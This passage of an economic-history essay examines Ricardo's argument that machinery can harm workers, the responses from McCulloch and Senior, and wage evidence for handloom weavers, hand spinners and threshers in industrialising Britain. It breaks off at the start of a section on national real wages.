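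In Ricardo's example, a capitalist with £20,000 of capital both farms and manufactures necessaries. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in a stock of food and necessaries, which supports his workers for the year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the stock and leaves him a profit of £2,000, or 10% of his whole capital. He spends this profit on himself.

Then for one year he has half his men build a machine while the other half go on producing food and necessaries. He pays £13,000 in wages as usual. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods, which leaves £5,500 to pay workers the following year.

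| In pounds | Before | While the men build the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | 15,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Profit | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Buildings, tools and machine at year's end | 7,000 | 14,500 | 14,500 |
| Total capital at year's end | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The capitalist is as rich as before, but the fund for wages has fallen by 58%. The workers he keeps are more productive, since each pound of wages now yields £1.36 of goods, up from £1.15.

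Ricardo traced his old mistake to the assumption that whatever raised a country's net produce would also raise its gross produce. Gross produce is everything a country makes, including what its workers live on, and net produce is the part left over for profits and rent. An employer looks only at the net produce, so he will install a machine that maintains his profit even if it halves the output that supports his workers. Ricardo concluded that the labouring class's opinion that machinery frequently harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

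Ricardo then qualified this heavily. If the machine were productive enough for the new net produce to match the old gross produce, nobody would have to lose work and every class would gain. He had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but real machines arrive gradually and are mostly funded by new savings, not by capital that already pays workers. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more out of the same profit, and those yearly savings "must soon create a fund" larger than the one the machine had used up. He also opposed policies that discouraged machinery. He argued that using machines at home would slow the growth of demand for labour, but discouraging them would send capital abroad, and that capital would no longer employ any workers at home.

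Even with these qualifications, Ricardo did not return to his old position. He still expected demand for labour to grow more slowly than capital. As population rose, food would become more expensive, wages would have to rise too, and employers would put a larger share of each year's savings into machines.

Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, worked out the assumptions that Ricardo's numbers require. In their reconstruction, the economy is not growing, and the machine suits only land that is better than the worst in use, so food gets no cheaper and landlords collect the gain as rent. These are strong assumptions, but Freni and Salvadori think they serve to isolate the effect and do not prove it rare. In a growing economy, they say, new jobs would absorb the displaced workers and the harm would be a temporary slowdown. They give less weight to the point that invention is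 gradual, because without growth, a slower spread of machines would probably save some jobs but still leave employment lower than before.

### McCulloch and Senior reply

McCulloch had reason to feel badly treated. In January 1820 he had written that the first effect of investing in a machine was to lower wages. Ricardo's letter that March changed his mind, and he wrote his 1821 article as a result. Two months after it appeared, Ricardo's new edition was on sale with the opposite view. McCulloch complained in June that nothing could do their science more harm than a leading economist defending opinions one day and giving them up the next. He added that if Ricardo was now right, "the laws against the Luddites are a disgrace to the Statute book".

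His first objection was that a manufacturer installs a machine only if it makes goods more cheaply, and cheaper goods benefit everyone. Ricardo answered that low prices do little for a community in which fewer people have wages to spend. He thought his conclusions were as demonstrable as the truths of geometry.

McCulloch then raised a better objection, that output could not fall without prices rising. In his textbook he imagined a capitalist who makes £1,000 a year on £10,000 and replaces all his workers with a machine that hardly wears out. By Ricardo's reasoning, this man would be content to make one-eleventh as much cloth as before, because that would cover his profit. McCulloch replied that nobody would tie up a fortune in a machine, exposed to changes in fashion, to earn what he was already earning. He wrote that machines always increase the gross produce.

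Senior accepted the logic of Ricardo's example but thought it had no practical importance. He retold it with people in place of money. Twenty men produce enough to support twenty-six, so the other six can make goods for the capitalist. Ten of the twenty then spend a year building a machine. Seven men can work it, but it supports only thirteen. Senior pointed out that the harm comes entirely from the cost of building the machine. If it had supported thirty men, or if the capitalist had built it with the labour that made his own luxuries, the fund for wages would have grown. Senior knew of no recorded case in which inanimate machinery had reduced a country's output.

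Senior made an exception for horses, because feeding them takes land that could feed people. When a landlord turns the plots of fifty families into one farm, worked by ten families and ten horses, the land may feed only thirty families. He thought this was happening in Ireland and causing much of the distress there.

The evidence on output favours McCulloch and Senior. By Senior's figures, the cotton cloth that Britain made for its own use rose from an average of 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28, while the power loom was spreading. Ricardo had written that his example applied equally to a clothier or cotton manufacturer, who would make less cloth after buying the machine. His mechanism therefore can't explain why the handloom weavers' pay collapsed while their industry was making more cloth than ever. He saw that machines could harm workers, but he gave the wrong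 cause, at least for cotton. McCulloch and Senior were wrong to think that higher output settled the matter, because it did not restore the weavers' wages.

Economists argued about Ricardo's example for well over a century. Ishii reports that Knut Wicksell and others rejected it for much the same reason as McCulloch, that an efficient market would not allow it. Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo in the 1980s, arguing that the example is compatible with an efficient market. Economists call a market efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and such a market can still leave workers poorer than they were before the machine.

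### What changed Ricardo's mind

Ricardo's change of mind can be dated fairly closely, though the reason for it is less certain. Online Library of Liberty's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, Piero Sraffa's introduction to the standard edition, places the change between 29 November 1820, when Ricardo apparently still held his old view, and 12 March 1821, when Thomas Malthus told another economist that Ricardo had changed it.

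One possible reason Ricardo changed his mind is a pamphlet by John Barton, a founder of the savings bank in Chichester. Barton's *Observations on the circumstances which influence the condition of the labouring classes* (1817) argued that demand for labour grows only with the capital that pays wages, not with the capital spent on machines. Ricardo quotes the pamphlet with approval in the new chapter, and his own reasoning is close to Barton's. But he had already rejected the argument in a letter to Barton in May 1817, shortly before the pamphlet came out, and again in March 1820, when McCulloch took it up. An encyclopaedia entry, *Barton, John*, suggests that Ricardo probably read the pamphlet at once and missed its significance.

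Ricardo met Barton's idea again in 1820, when Malthus quoted it in a book. That autumn Ricardo wrote notes on the book. In his note on the passage about Barton, he wrote that if capital goes into machinery "there will be little demand for an increased quantity of labour". In another, he asked whether replacing men with horses would not hurt the working classes, a case that reappears in the chapter. Yet in a third he still credited labour-saving inventions with "unmixed advantages". Barton's influence on Ricardo is therefore well documented, though it took three years and came partly through Malthus.

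When Ricardo died in 1823, an acquaintance named Mallet wrote in his diary that an objection he had raised at Ricardo's dinner table about three years earlier had led Ricardo to reconsider and write the chapter. Mallet said Ricardo had told him this himself. The testimony is direct and the date fits, but the story flatters Mallet.

Acemoglu and Johnson think events influenced Ricardo more. They point to the weavers' protests and the Peterloo Massacre of August 1819, when the authorities broke up a reform meeting in Manchester by force. They also believe he saw evidence of poverty while serving on a committee on the poor laws. They acknowledge that nobody has found exactly when he changed his mind.

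The parliamentary record makes their explanation less likely. Cannan, in *Ricardo in Parliament*, notes that the committee took very little evidence and no general evidence, so Ricardo did not have to study the subject. Ricardo's speech denying that machinery reduced the demand for labour came four months after Peterloo. In June 1820, when John Maxwell asked for a committee on the cotton weavers and suggested taxing power looms, Ricardo replied that the government should remove restrictions on trade. His main example in the chapter is a farmer, and he does not mention the distress of the handloom weavers. That distress may have made him more open to Barton's argument, but this is a guess. As far as the documents show, he reached the workers' conclusion by reasoning about capital, without using their evidence.

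### The same dispute as a question of tasks

Many economists now analyse automation in terms of tasks rather than a fund for wages. In the version Acemoglu and Johnson summarise, a machine first displaces workers from some of their tasks. It also cuts costs, which can lead the industry to sell more and hire more people for the remaining tasks, or lead other industries to hire, a result known as the productivity effect. New tasks for people are a separate and usually stronger source of demand for labour.

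The total wage bill equals the value of output multiplied by the labour share. Displacement lowers the labour share, the productivity effect raises output, and new tasks raise both. McCulloch's argument was almost entirely about output, and he assumed labour would keep its share. In Ricardo's example, output halves and the labour share falls from 87% to 73%. But the wage bill can fall even while output grows, if the labour share falls far enough, which is closer to what happened in cotton weaving.

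Employers decide whether to hire based on what one more worker would add, the marginal product, rather than on average output per worker. In the Cobb-Douglas function, the formula economists most often use for production, the two always move in proportion, so higher productivity means higher wages. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that this is a property of the formula and that automation can change the average and the marginal product by different proportions.

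An invented workshop shows how. A hundred people work 40 hours a week at £10 an hour making chairs. Each chair takes six hours of cutting and four of assembly, so it costs £100, excluding the wood. The workshop sells 400 chairs a week, and if the price halved, customers would buy four times as many. Then a machine takes over the cutting, at a cost of either £50 or £5 per chair in the table. The last column adds a new task to the £50 case, three hours spent fitting each chair to its buyer, for which customers willingly pay the full £30.

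| | No machine | Machine at £50 a chair | Machine at £5 a chair | Machine at £50, plus new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a chair | £100 | £90 | £45 | £120 |
| Chairs sold per week | 400 | 494 | 1,975 | 494 |
| Chairs per worker per week | 4 | 10 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Workers | 100 | 49 | 198 | 86 |
| Labour share | 100% | 44% | 89% | 58% |

Output per worker rises two and a half times with either machine, but one halves the workforce and the other doubles it, because they differ in how much cheaper they are than the £60 of cutting they replace. A saving of £10 barely lowers the price, so it attracts few extra customers. The new task brings back most of the lost jobs while lowering the number of chairs per worker. The example holds wages fixed. If they could fall, the workshop would keep more people on lower pay, which is closer to what happened to the handloom weavers.

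Cotton spinning resembled the cheap machine. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. Yarn became so cheap that the demand for weavers soared. But the power loom was hardly faster than a handloom in the first decade of the nineteenth century, according to the historian David Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast.

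Jobs lost in the workshop may be replaced elsewhere in the country. If the whole £50 went in wages to the people who built the machine, much of the work would only have moved. If it went to an owner, the effect would depend on what the owner did with it. Freni and Salvadori calculate how much this matters in Ricardo's example, where landlords receive the gain. If the landlords buy luxuries made by hand, total employment recovers once the machine yields 8,250 extra units of corn. If making the luxuries takes as much equipment per worker as growing corn does, recovery is certain only above 165,000 units, twenty times as much. Ricardo had noticed that the way the rich spent their money affected employment, and he thought workers would do better if they spent it on servants. Senior disagreed, partly because a servant's work produces nothing lasting, whereas clothes and furniture often pass to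 poorer people after the first buyer. He also thought that artisans built up more skill and savings than servants did.

Acemoglu and Johnson add bargaining power, which the classical economists mostly left out of this argument. Even when a new machine makes each worker more valuable, employers may keep the gain if workers cannot organise or vote. Fewer than one in ten British men had the vote before 1832.

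### Conditions without dates

These models are most useful for working out when each side is right. The economists' forecast holds where machines save a great deal of money, where customers want much more of the product or of something else that takes labour to make, and where displaced workers can get into the trades that are growing. The workers' forecast holds where the saving is small, where the gain goes to people who spend it on things that need little labour, or where other trades are full. According to the MPs who inquired into the weavers' situation, other trades were full for the weavers of 1827, which nobody could have learned from theory.

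The models are much less specific about how long recovery takes. Ricardo expected it "soon", Senior thought the harm from building a machine was temporary, and McCulloch allowed whatever period the workers needed to move, but none of them gave a number.

Ricardo's example lets us estimate how long recovery would take, if we add an assumption of our own about how much the capitalist saves. To employ everyone again, the fund for wages must grow from £5,500 back to £13,000. Suppose profits stay at 10%. If the capitalist saves half of them and spends all his savings on hiring, the fund recovers in about seven years. If he saves a tenth, it takes about 32 years. If he saves a tenth and puts half of that into more machines, as Ricardo's remarks about rising wages would lead us to expect, it takes about 56. A man who lost his job at 30 would be about 37, 62 or 86 when the fund recovered, and all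 three results are consistent with Ricardo's theory.

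## Wage records of single trades: weavers, hand spinners and threshers

Ricardo's theory allowed for a recovery in seven years or in fifty-six, so we need earnings records to find out how long displaced workers waited. The records are fullest for cotton handloom weavers, because Parliament investigated them so often. Hand spinners were a larger group, but nobody kept a continuous record of their pay. We know about them, and about the farm labourers who threshed corn by hand, from parish surveys, pamphlets and newspaper advertisements.

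### What a handloom weaver earned

Weavers had no fixed wage. A manufacturer supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid by the piece, so a weaver's income depended on the rate and on how much they wove. The simplest way to estimate weekly pay is to collect what people at the time said weavers earned. George Henry Wood did so in 1910, and Acemoglu and Johnson rely on his series. A handloom weaver earned 240 old pence (20 shillings) a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Workers in cotton factories earned about 120 pence a week from 1806 to 1820. Weavers therefore went from earning twice as much as factory workers in 1806 to about a fifth less in 1820.

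These figures probably understate the fall, because weavers seem to have worked longer as rates dropped. Acemoglu and Johnson mention a suggestion that a weaver could earn 40 shillings in a four-day week before 1800, whereas by the 1830s the usual impression was of weavers working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. On those numbers, daily pay fell by about nine-tenths, though the 40 shillings may describe only the best weavers.

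Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, works out weavers' pay from the price of cloth:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of its yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

He applies this to printer's cloth, a standard cotton fabric of the time. A good male weaver would have finished just over two 29-yard pieces in a 47.5-hour week. Between 1800 and 1814 a piece sold for 279 pence on average and contained 189 pence of yarn, which left 90 pence for the manufacturer and the weaver together.

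Yarn made up two-thirds of the price of cloth, so even a modest fall in that price could severely cut a weaver's earnings. If the price of a piece fell by 10%, or 28 pence, while the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's own costs stayed the same, the weaver would lose about 59 pence a week. The most he could have earned before the fall was 190 pence, so he would lose close to a third of it.

Allen estimates that weavers of printer's cloth earned more than building labourers from the late 1790s until about 1817. This is compatible with Wood's series, since weavers' pay could fall for years from a very high level and still exceed labourers' pay. The two groups had earned about the same around 1770, but by the middle of the nineteenth century the labourers earned three to four times as much.

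Hand weavers' pay fell far enough to pull down average pay in Britain's most inventive industry. In 1806 there were 184,000 hand weavers earning 240 pence and 90,000 factory workers earning 121, an average of 201 pence. In 1820 there were 240,000 weavers earning 99 pence and 126,000 factory workers earning 124, an average of 108. Average pay nearly halved in fourteen years while the number of jobs grew by a third. Almost none of the fall came from people moving between the two kinds of work, since the 1820 average would have been 107 if the proportions had stayed as they were in 1806.

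### What the pay would buy

The committee of MPs that took up the weavers' case in 1835 worked out how much food a week's pay would buy.

| Years | Weekly pay | Food it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 281 lb |
| 1804–11 | 20s | 238 lb |
| 1811–18 | 14s 7d | 131 lb |
| 1818–25 | 8s 9d | 108 lb |
| 1825–32 | 6s 4d | 83 lb |
| 1832–34 | 5s 6d | 83 lb |

The figure of 281 pounds is an average over four foods, although the weaver whom John Maxwell quoted in the Commons that year gave it as flour. Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, explains that the calculation assumes a weaver spent equal sums on flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The pay of 1797–1804 would have bought 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat, which average 281. Potatoes make up most of that weight. The old wage would have bought about a third as much flour as the House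 was told.

The mistake exaggerates how well weavers had once lived, but it makes little difference to the size of the fall. The food a wage could buy dropped by 70%, a little less than the 79% drop in the wage itself, because food became cheaper after the war. Chapman thought these figures came from the worst-paid end of the trade, though they held roughly for a large part of it. He put the total fall in weavers' pay at 60% to 80%.

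Robert Peel claimed in 1823 that weavers could live "in comparative comfort". That is hard to accept, although cheaper food did offset part of the fall in their pay. Between 1811–18 and 1818–25 money pay fell by 40%, but the food it bought fell by only 18%. Even so, the pay of 1818–25 bought well under half of what weavers could buy around 1800. Wood also recorded the budget of a weaving family of six near Colne, in Lancashire. In 1814 they had 46s 9d a week left after paying for the upkeep and rent of their looms. By 1823 they had 15s 9d, or about 2s 7d a head for food, clothing and everything else.

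Weavers' earnings varied widely in both the 1790s and the 1830s. According to Chapman, the commissioners who investigated the trade from 1839 found that people on the most skilled work still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, while those whose work needed neither skill nor strength suffered most. The usual picture of the good years comes from William Radcliffe's 1828 memoir, *On Power Looms*, which calls 1788 to 1803 the golden age of the trade and describes families who brought home 40 to 120 shillings a week and owned clocks in mahogany cases. But Radcliffe had been an employer, and he was recalling his own neighbourhood decades later. In August 1793 the Oldham diarist Rowbottom, quoted by Chapman, wrote that weavers of fustian, a coarse cotton cloth, could hardly earn the common necessaries of life.

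The later pay records also slightly understate what some families had to live on, because some weavers sold part of their employers' yarn to dealers known as "mooters". This extra income does not suggest that the families were comfortable, as one master opposed strong measures against the practice because he feared that many weavers could not live without it.

### Overcrowding, peace and the power loom

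Comparing Wood's employment estimates with the number of power looms and the Colne family's earnings helps show when the damage from machinery occurred.

| Year | Cotton hand weavers | Weavers in factories | Power looms | Colne family's weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 52s (in 1814) |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 14,150 | 23s |
| 1825 | 240,000 | 49,000 | no estimate | 19s |
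| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 | 12s |

Weavers' pay fell long before there were many power looms. Chapman cites a parliamentary report of 1808 in which the average weaving price dropped from £5 in September 1802 to £2 5s in March 1808. In another of his examples, a weaver's pay for a piece of cambric fell from 31s 6d in 1800 to about 22s in 1810 and 12s in 1820.

Allen's technical figures allow a rough estimate of how much cloth the power looms could have made. By 1820 a power loom worked at about the same speed as a good hand weaver but ran for 12 to 14 hours a day. If factories worked six days a week, one power loom did the work of about 1.6 hand weavers. The looms of 1813 could then have replaced fewer than 2% of the hand weavers, and those of 1820 about 10%. By 1833, when the looms were faster and more numerous, they could have matched the output of all the remaining hand weavers.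 The estimate assumes that all hand weavers were as productive as Allen's good male worker, so it somewhat understates the importance of the power loom. But the error would have to be very large for the 2,400 looms of 1813 to explain the halving of pay before that year.

Overcrowding explains part of the fall. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and the number of hand weavers had doubled since 1788. Employers paid hand weavers a total of about £184,000 a week in 1806 and £99,000 in 1820. If the total had stayed the same, the larger number of weavers in 1820 would have received 184 pence each instead of 99. Overcrowding therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of the fall. This is only a rough split, since the extra weavers also made extra cloth, which lowered its price.

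The end of the war explains another part of the fall in weavers' earnings. The Colne family's earnings fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to 27 in 1816, far too quickly for the spread of power looms to be the reason. Chapman doubted that the postwar slump fully explained the fall, because other trades suffered less and the weavers' distress kept getting worse.

Earlier recoveries in trade had raised weavers' pay, and the Colne family earned a fifth more in 1821 than in 1820. During the boom of the mid-1820s, however, the family's earnings fell from 23 shillings in 1822 to 19 in 1825, while a Northumberland coal miner's daily pay rose from 2.7 to 3.9 shillings. Manufacturers were installing power looms fastest in those years. After the crash of 1826, the family never earned 15 shillings again. The power loom did little to start the collapse in weavers' pay, but it is the best explanation of why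 pay never recovered.

Power looms had done Lancashire weavers little harm by 1812, so those who burned the steam looms at Westhoughton that year were acting on a forecast of harm.

Allen also argues that the weavers' own prosperity brought the power loom into use. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 was only about half as fast as a good hand weaver. It still covered its costs because factories ran longer hours, employed women at lower pay, and used a new machine that starched the warp, the lengthwise threads, before they went on the loom, so that one weaver and an assistant could mind two looms. Allen calculates that at the cloth prices of 1800–14, a mill with this equipment needed a loom speed of 38 shuttle crossings a minute to return 15% a year, and Horrocks's loom ran at 35. If weavers had earned no more than building labourers, cloth would have sold for 249 pence a piece instead of 279,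 and a power loom would have needed a speed of about 64 to break even, which inventors did not reach until 1822.

He concludes that without the golden age nobody might have developed the power loom. That seems too strong, given how many people were working on the problem, but a delay of some years is plausible. Ulster's linen trade is evidence for his argument. Power looms could weave linen after small changes, but Ulster manufacturers kept weaving by hand through the 1840s because labour was cheap, and they switched in the 1850s after the Famine had raised wages.

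The Ulster case also supports Ricardo's point to McCulloch in 1820 that low wages take away the employer's reason to buy a machine. It strengthens the case against a minimum wage for weavers too, because a minimum would have raised the price of cloth and made power looms more profitable. In 1809, when the looms were slow and few, a minimum would probably have sped up their spread. By 1835 looms were about 50% faster than hand weavers, and a minimum that masters obeyed might have ended the hand trade within a few years. That would still have been some way short of Poulett Thomson's tenfold distress, since many weavers were already close to destitution.

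### Why weavers stayed

In 1831, 240,000 people were still weaving by hand, which seems odd if factories paid more. David Landes attributed this to obstinacy, because the men would not give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline. There is some truth in this. E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, wrote that people had once thought of factories as workhouses for pauper children, and that a man who entered the mill fell to the status of a "hand".

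But few factory jobs were open to such men. In 1820 power-loom mills employed 11,000 people, fewer than one for every twenty hand weavers. According to Chapman, the first power-loom weavers were nearly all women, helped by children. In 1824 these mills usually employed men only to dress the warps. Chapman also notes that some weavers could not spare the few days it took to learn new work, or the 20 shillings it cost to refit a loom, and that debts to employers tied others to the trade. People did change when they could, and whole villages switched from cotton to linen.

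The number of hand weavers fell quickly once factories had grown, from 240,000 in 1831 to 53,000 in 1847. If a working life lasted forty years and nobody new had taken up the loom, retirement would have removed only about 40% of them by 1847. About 90,000 more must have left early or died. Average wages don't show whether those who left did better elsewhere.

### Hand spinners in cotton and in wool

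Spinning comes before weaving in making cloth, and it was also automated first. Before about 1770, women and children spun yarn at home on wheels. Several spinning machines then appeared within a few years. The jenny let one person spin many threads at once by hand, the water frame suited factories, and the mule combined features of both.

James Ogden's *A Description of Manchester* (1783) records how cotton workers received the first spinning jennies. Weavers destroyed some of them because they expected manufacturers to demand finer cloth at the old prices. A magistrate, Dorning Rasbotham, then printed an address to persuade the weavers that jennies were in their "true interest", since spinners were scarce and had long charged them high prices. He reminded them that they had raised the same outcry against the fly shuttle, an earlier improvement to the loom, which had done them no harm. Rasbotham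 was right for about twenty years, as the cheap yarn led directly to the weavers' golden age.

Later the jenny owners felt threatened, and they and their neighbours smashed some of the new water-powered machines. Ogden thought them deluded. The water frame made strong thread for the warp, but he believed that no such machine could make the softer thread for the weft, which runs across the cloth. More warp would therefore raise both the demand for jenny-spun weft and its price. He reported that this had already happened with muslins. But Samuel Crompton's mule, finished in 1779, spun both kinds of thread. By 1811, on Crompton's own count, mules had 4.6 million spindles and jennies 156,000, about 3% of the total.

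The Hammonds' claim that the growing cotton trade soon absorbed displaced spinners therefore needs some qualification. Radcliffe wrote that between 1770 and 1788 people in his district put away nearly all their hand wheels. Some families earned three or four times as much as before, others lost what they had, and the district as a whole was "not much benefited". The poor rate, a local tax that had hardly existed there, began to matter. Weaving took on everyone only after 1788, so a woman who lost her spinning work in the 1770s could wait a decade or more. The new spinning jobs also went to different people. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* (2024) uses the business records of Samuel Oldknow, a pioneer of fine cotton, to trace how the mule turned spinning from women's work into men's, chiefly because the early machines took strength to operate. A family could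 therefore gain from the change while the woman who had done the spinning lost her own earnings.

The loss of hand spinning was worse in wool than in cotton. *Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning*, a pamphlet of about 1794 that Modern History Sourcebook reprints in extracts, argued that the two trades were not comparable. Cotton workers lived near the new mills and the new weaving, but women spun wool in almost every parish. A wheel cost two shillings, a child could use it from the age of five, and a wife with four children could add six or seven shillings a week to her husband's wage. In many counties the writer had visited, there was no hand spinning left. The men who combed wool might find other work, but a labourer's wife had only field work, which she often could not do while pregnant or nursing. The writer predicted that a widow who could once have kept herself by spinning "must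 become a parish pauper".

Six or seven shillings is nearly what a farm labourer earned for six days' work, which was about 7s 3d at the average rate Acemoglu and Johnson give for the 1790s. The figure is not absurd, since it was the income of five people and Radcliffe remembered spinners earning one to three shillings each. But the economic historians Humphries and Schneider caution that spinners never earned as much as some commentators claimed. They describe the money as a useful supplement that could keep a single woman independent, but not a woman with children.

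Historians disagree about spinners' pay. Allen thinks that women's high earnings made the spinning machines worth inventing, just as weavers' earnings later did for the power loom. He reckons that a hard-working young spinner could earn about eight pence a day. Humphries and Schneider dispute that estimate in *Wages at the Wheel*, and Schneider reports in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* that spinners' wages did not rise in the eighteenth century, so they can't explain why the machines appeared when they did. Allen has defended his figures. Both sides agree on what followed, which Allen describes as the first large-scale technological unemployment.

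Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, were spinning in Britain around 1770. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier stage of the same research, estimates that up to 20% of women and children spun. The whole cotton industry employed 366,000 people in 1820, so even if former spinners had filled every job, nearly half of the 700,000 would still have been without one. Factory spinning employed less than 1% of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

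There were no unemployment statistics in this period, so Schneider compared what observers reported about women's work at different dates. Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770, found work widely available to women and spinning in more than half of the places he described. The Poor Law Commission surveyed parishes in the early 1830s. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, 14% reported none, and 19% reported seasonal work. The first and last groups partly overlap. Among the places that appear in both sources, Young had found spinning in more than 40% and a shortage of women's work in just one. In the 1830s none of them reported any spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

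This is good evidence that the jobs disappeared and that nothing comparable replaced them in the countryside, but weaker evidence of how much of the later shortage spinning machines caused. Humphries and Schneider note that grain farms were also hiring fewer people in these years. When Frederick Eden surveyed the poor in 1797, three years after the pamphlet described whole counties without spinning, he found only a handful of places with little or seasonal work. Eden covered fewer places than Young, and the machines took over wool and flax later than cotton, so both accounts may be accurate for the places they describe.

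Humphries and Schneider estimate that spinners in the new mills earned about twice as much in the 1790s as hand spinners had earned over the century. But the mills stood in a few northern valleys, and employers wanted women and children but had little work for husbands. Many took orphans from the workhouses because families would not come. In the villages, women became dependent on men whose wages could not yet support a household, and these families often had to ask the parish for relief. This is the clearest case against the view of Mokyr and colleagues that the Industrial Revolution produced little long-term unemployment. Unemployed spinners are easy to miss because few had a formal occupation and most had combined spinning with other work. Losing it left them short of work for part of the year. Schneider calls the case unusual because so many people spun by hand and output per worker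 rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

### Threshers and the riots of 1830

Families in the grain counties lost a second winter income when farmers bought threshing machines. Threshing separates the grain from the husk, and labourers did it by swinging a flail in a barn for months after the harvest. The work could provide up to half of a labourer's winter earnings. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. Farmers adopted the machines faster after 1810, when the machines became cheaper and more reliable. This created no skilled jobs, since horses, women and boys did the remaining work. The Captain Swing riots broke out in Kent in August 1830, and more than 3,000 incidents followed in 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year, and a special commission passed 252 death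 sentences.

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested whether the riots were more common in parishes with threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements, mostly for farm sales, that mentioned the machines. They added machines listed in official farming surveys and matched the results to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes where they found a machine, compared with 13.6% of those where they found none.

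That comparison could mislead because, for example, farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Clay parishes were otherwise much like the rest, with similar poor relief and occupations and no less rioting before 1830. They had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, so the difference in machines likely explains the difference in riots. The test would fail if wheat districts had some other grievance that surfaced only in 1830, but it is hard to think of one that fits.

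Their estimate that each extra machine led to more than six extra riots counts only machines advertised in newspapers, which missed most of them. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine had advertised one. If newspapers recorded one machine in nine everywhere, dividing the estimate by nine gives less than one extra riot per machine.

In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the rest. This roughly fits the compensation argument, since people who could walk to a new job had less reason to riot. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had been able to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because they could not apply the soil test to the smaller groups.

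Riots reflect what labourers feared, so unemployment is better evidence of how threshing machines affected them. Caprettini and Voth give winter unemployment in 1834 as 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. Their table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8%, so these figures are probably the rise in unemployment from summer to winter. Either way, the difference is about two percentage points, with no difference in summer. We would expect this pattern if the machines had taken winter work. The effect is small, perhaps because rioters had destroyed so many machines by then, or because farmers shared out the remaining work.

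### Scoring the forecasts

These records are enough to score seven forecasts.

| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rasbotham, before 1783: jennies will benefit weavers | Pay was high until about 1800 | Right for about twenty years |
| Ogden, 1783: water frames will raise the price of jenny yarn | True at first, but mules had replaced most jennies by 1811 | Right only briefly |
| Pamphlet on wool, about 1794: spinners' families will need parish relief | Little women's work in many parishes by the 1830s, and frequent reliance on relief | Largely right |
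| Cotton weavers, 1809: they will sink without a minimum wage | Weekly pay fell from 240d in 1806 to 75d in 1830 | Right |
| Committee of MPs, 1811: the weavers' distress is temporary | Pay never recovered | Wrong |
| Stockport petitioners, 1823: machinery will leave a large population without support | Hand weavers fell from 240,000 in 1831 to 53,000 in 1847 | Right about the trade, unknown for those who left it |
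| Farm labourers, 1830: threshing machines will take their winter work | Winter unemployment was higher where machines had spread | Right, though the measured loss is small |

By 1809 weavers' rates had been falling for years, so the petitioners only had to predict that they would keep falling. The writer on wool spinning deserves more credit for describing in 1794 a shortage of work that Eden could hardly find in 1797 but that was common by the 1830s.

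The Stockport petitioners of May 1823 made the hardest forecast of the group, because there were then as many hand weavers as there had ever been. George Philips had told the Commons a month earlier that machinery had not hurt the weavers. He was nearly right about the past, since overcrowding in the trade and the end of the war had done most of the damage. But the number of weavers in factories rose from 15,000 in 1823 to 45,000 a year later.

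## National wage records: the Engels' pause

Ricardo told the Commons in 1823 that machinery could harm "the working classes generally". Pay records from one trade can't test a claim that broad, because weavers who gave up the loom may have earned more elsewhere, and cheap cloth helped people who had never woven any. Testing it requires a yearly national average of what British workers could buy with their pay. Between 1780 and 1840 that average rose by an eighth or by nearly a half, depending on which economic historian's series one uses.

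### Building a national real wage

The usual starting point is a series of real earnings that Charles Feinstein published in 1998. He averaged money earnings across many occupations, weighting each by its number of workers. Most of the earnings data came from records that George Henry Wood and the statistician A. L. Bowley had collected. He then divided the average by a cost-of-living index, which tracks the price of a basket of goods that a working family would buy.

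Each item in the basket has a weight equal to its share of the family's spending. In the basket that Robert Allen put together in 2007, food takes 73.5% of spending, including 28.5% for bread and flour and 11% for beer. Rent takes 11% and clothing 8%. The weights can change the measured real wage a good deal. If the price of bread doubles while wages and all other prices stay the same, a basket that is 30% bread becomes 30% more expensive, and the real wage falls by 23%. If bread is 18.5% of the basket, the real wage falls by 16%.

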